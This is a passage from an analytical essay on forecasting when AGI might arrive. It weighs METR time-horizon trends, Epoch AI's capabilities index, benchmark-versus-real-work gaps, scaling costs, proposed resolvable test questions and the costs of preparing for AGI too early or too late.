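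Passing a test may also rule out only one kind of limit. Suppose the 80 percent consists of 30 points for a limit on reasoning and 50 for a limit on lasting learning. If a system then passes a test that a limit on reasoning would have made impossible, the 30 points are eliminated. The 50 remain, because a limit on lasting learning would not have stopped the system from passing. The chance of some limit falls to 50/70, or 71 percent, and further tests of reasoning will not lower it. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is strong evidence against a limit on mathematical reasoning, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can learn a job over several years.

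The 0.3, the chance that a limited system would pass the test, is the hardest number to get right. If it was really 0.6, the first pass lowers confidence in the limit only from 80 percent to 75. After a pass, a believer in scaling may be tempted to say that a limited system could hardly have managed it, and a sceptic may be tempted to say that the test was always easy. Forecasters should therefore write down the chance of a pass with and without the limit before they see the result.

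### METR's time horizons

Another way to forecast is to extend a trend. The best-known one comes from METR, which plots models' time horizons (the lengths of task they can complete) against their release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it:

1. Software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, usually about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the times were unusable, so METR uses an expert's value instead.
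2. Each model attempts the tasks by itself several times, and a program marks the results.
3. A statistical program fits a curve to the model's successes: ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β·log₂(t). P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β shows how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the t at which P is one half. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

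By this method, GPT-4 had a 50 percent horizon of about four minutes. The doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In May 2026, METR added the highest value so far, "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as much as METR's tasks could reliably measure. At 80 percent reliability, the same model's horizon is about four hours, according to Naam.

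On 20 November, METR released longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities still grow exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

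#### How solid is the trend?

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, but this error would not change the growth rate. The growth rate could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because those tasks would take typical engineers longer than METR recorded. METR has not published the data needed to test this.

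Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they compared their estimates of how hard each task is for AI with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that doublings of the horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Nobody knows whether tasks that take people weeks or months include another range where difficulty hardly rises, or one where it rises unusually fast.

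METR's curve is also only a description. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out that the curve has no model of how an AI solves a problem behind it, so it doesn't explain why success should continue to extend to longer tasks.

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks do. It combines many benchmarks using item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, based on which models did well on which tests. If a newer model beats an older one on a test that both took, and also does fairly well on a test that was far too hard for the older one, the method can place both models and both tests on the same scale.

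Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 on this scale in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Naam notes that among the models METR tested, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the field gains 14 points a year. At that rate, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's faster rate. Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

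A point on the index has no meaning outside it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of a constant size, as a thermometer does. If that is right, the shape of the trend on the index cannot prove that ability itself is growing steadily or accelerating. The index can still show that one model is better than another.

The latest figures also depend on which models they include. Anthropic's version of the index rose 1.7 times as fast as before, according to the company's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's later figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes unreleased models (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate.

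### Benchmarks and real work

A trend that holds on benchmarks may not hold at work. Naam compares the two using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research. At 80 percent reliability, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons implied by the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how tasks are timed. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may finish the same task up to ten times faster.

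Naam also says that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than the forecasts implied. The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October show how this can happen while the agents clearly improve. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two figures, for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these rough horizons:

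| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The last row is only a rough estimate, because it comes from a curve fitted to only two figures and the 80 percent values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that the agents now succeed much more often on long tasks but have become only a little more dependable on short ones. Both sides of the debate over scaling can find support here, since believers can cite the first row and sceptics can cite the second.

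The choice of row matters a great deal for a forecast. Suppose someone wants to know when AI will be able to complete a year of work, or 2,000 hours, with 80 percent reliability:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (METR's tasks) | 3 years | 5 years | 14 years |
| 16 minutes (research at OpenAI) | 4 years | 8 years | 20 years |

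Starting 15 times lower delays the forecast date by little more than a year at the fastest growth rate, because exponential growth quickly makes up the difference. A slower doubling time adds a delay of a decade or more. Whether performance on real work is improving as fast as performance on benchmarks therefore matters more than the size of the gap today, and a few months of OpenAI's data are too little to settle that question.

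### Do the trends already include new inventions?

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that extending a trend doesn't require assuming that the current paradigm has no limit. In the past, Alexander writes, new paradigms let scaling continue once the old ones had stopped turning extra computing power into results. If the next one does the same, a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what the new paradigm will be or choosing a value for p.

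METR's series starts in 2019, so it includes some inventions, such as training on human feedback in 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that inventions of about that size will keep coming. But the transformer came two years before the series begins, so the trend is no evidence about how often larger advances occur. If AGI needs a larger advance, the trend could flatten for years while researchers look for it.

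The trends could probably continue in the short run without new inventions. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, though METR said it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident in that conclusion.

Scaling up today's systems becomes much harder over ten years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that computing power for leading models grows four- to sixfold a year, and that the largest training runs in early 2026 cost between $100 million and $1 billion. If computing power grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much of it each year, the cost of a run more than triples annually. A $1 billion run becomes a $10 billion run in about two years and a $100 billion run in about four. Few companies could pay for the next step after that. Sarma and colleagues also cite an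 estimate that language models will use up the good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers would then have to rely more on text generated by models and on practice tasks that can be marked automatically.

How much of the recent speed-up can last is uncertain. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR attributes most of the speed-up at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, which could continue as better AI speeds up further research. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. If they are right, it will fade when spending stops accelerating.

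Trends are therefore decent evidence for the next two or three years and much weaker evidence for the next ten. In the formula, they are a reason not to set S very low. They are little help in estimating p, because a trend that is about to hit a limit looks the same as one that will continue.

### The case for high confidence in a limit

A sceptic can accept everything AI has achieved in 2026 and still argue that p should be very low, because AGI also has to cover work that no one can mark automatically. Suppose AGI requires ten separate abilities and scaling has a 90 percent chance of supplying each. If the chances are independent, scaling has only a 35 percent chance of supplying all ten. The systems can therefore keep making real progress and still fall short of AGI because they lack a single ability. Sarma and colleagues similarly write that a system that beats people in 80 percent of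 fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains.

The sceptic can then point out that the failures cluster where reinforcement learning has no quick and easy way to grade an attempt. The models that solved FrontierMath could not design one test that METR's staff wanted to use. On real research, their 80 percent horizon is measured in minutes. Their weights are still fixed, and the notes they use in place of lasting learning have worked only on short tasks. If today's training improves only what a program can check, more of it will widen the gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work, as Naam thinks is already happening.

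This is a good argument for a p well below one half, but a weaker one for 5 percent, which would mean the forecaster expects to be wrong about only one such claim in twenty. Claims about what LLM-based systems would never do have failed more often than that, usually after a change in training. The ten abilities are also unlikely to be independent. An improvement in judgement would probably help with research, planning and law at the same time, which makes it more likely that scaling supplies all or several of the abilities together. If the chances were perfectly correlated, the 35 percent figure would be 90 percent.

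A forecaster can defend a p of 5 percent by defining the current paradigm so narrowly that any new training method counts as leaving it. But then the successor may need only the next training method, so N has to be high.

The sceptic needs a second argument to justify a low overall forecast. Researchers do not know what is missing, finding it may take several discoveries as deep as deep learning, existing chips may not suit the new methods, and LLMs may be least useful where nobody can check an idea quickly. Someone who finds this convincing can reasonably put N at 3 percent and the ten-year forecast at 6 percent. No evidence rules out these estimates, but they rest on a guess about discoveries that nobody has made, and a forecaster should be less sure of that guess than of any failure that can be observed today.

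### Two questions that time could settle

Sarma and colleagues suggest that models from training runs costing $10 billion or more would help show whether the current paradigm suffices. They would check whether these models improve on genuinely new kinds of task, on finding causes, and on long problems with many steps. Broad improvement would support the view that scaling is enough. If the models stayed brittle despite the enormous increase in computing power, that would strengthen the case for a limit. The researchers add that nobody yet knows how to design a test that reliably separates real generalisation from clever use of similar examples.

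The two questions below describe a test that somebody would have to build, because models can reach high scores on existing benchmarks within months. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath among the tests on which leading models were still well below experts. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored over 95 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

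**Question 1. By the end of 2030, will a system of the current paradigm complete at least 80 percent of a set of long, unfamiliar projects?** The set has to meet these conditions:

- An organisation independent of AI developers writes at least 50 projects after the model's training has ended, and keeps them private.
- Qualified people took a median of at least 80 working hours to complete each one.
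- At least half the projects require the system to find the cause of something by choosing its own experiments.
- Experts who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work grade the results.
- The model learned first by predicting the next token, and its weights stay fixed during the test. It may write notes and run code.

The answer is "no" if the best system tested falls short, and the question is void if nobody runs such a test.

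**Question 2. Will ten times the spending on training bring almost no improvement on the same projects?** This question compares two models from the same developer, an earlier one whose training run cost at most $1 billion and a later one whose run cost at least $10 billion. The answer is "yes" if the share of projects the later model completes is less than five percentage points higher than the earlier model's. The earlier model must have completed less than 60 percent, so that there is room to improve. The costs used are Epoch AI's estimates, and the question is void if no such pair has been tested by the end of 2030.

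The second question gives sceptics a prediction that would be unlikely to come true if they were wrong. A "no" would be less informative than a "yes". Developers improve their methods and increase their budgets between models, so a higher score would not show that scale alone had caused it. Flat results despite both changes would be hard for a believer in scaling to explain.

Such a test would be expensive by academic standards. Timing two people on each of 50 projects would take 8,000 hours of skilled work, or $800,000 at $100 an hour. That is less than 0.01 percent of the cost of a $10 billion training run.

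Before the results come in, forecasters can write down how each answer would change their beliefs. Someone who is 80 percent confident that there is a limit might put the chance of a "yes" to the first question at 10 percent if there is a limit and 60 percent if there is none. A "yes" should then lower their confidence to 40 percent, and a "no" should raise it to 90 percent.

### Preparing too early or too late

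A government has to act before anyone can answer these questions. Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument that it should prepare for early AGI, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may have to write rules in a panic. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a country that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for skilled staff and for ways to test AI systems and monitor progress, all of which are useful anyway.

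Preparation is worth its cost if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of needing it, is greater than that cost. If the chance is 35 percent, the harm has to be at least 2.9 times the cost, and if it is 26 percent, 3.8 times. Few decisions about a possible catastrophe are close enough for this difference to change them. At 6 percent, the most sceptical forecast in the table, the harm has to be about 17 times the cost, which rules out more measures but leaves many cheap ones worth taking.

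The objection is that early preparation can itself do harm. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on a distant danger can't be spent on present ones. Rules that are expensive to follow favour large companies over small ones. Limits on open models can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly written rules can stop defenders from using AI against attackers. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. The argument that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early also has no natural stopping point, since a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any expense.

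Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting with measures that are useful whether AGI comes in 2030, in 2050 or from a different paradigm, and tying other measures to evidence. Security rules should take effect when a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if it is not yet on sale. Governments can base help for workers on actual changes in employment, but they have to build the programmes beforehand. Sarma and colleagues also admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these preparations will not be ready in time.

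Preparations can also target the wrong kind of system. Reading a model's chain of thought, for example, may be useless with a successor that doesn't write one. For measures that work only on present systems, only the first term of the formula, p·S, applies, so confidence in a limit makes a large difference. With p at 0.24 this term is 17 percent, so a measure is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent is at least six times its cost. With p at 0.05 the term is 3.5 percent, and the harm has to be almost 29 times the cost. A confident sceptic can therefore reasonably reject expensive safeguards against AGI that only suit LLMs, unless they also reduce the harm LLMs already do. The sceptic has much less reason to reject preparations that would work for any kind of system.
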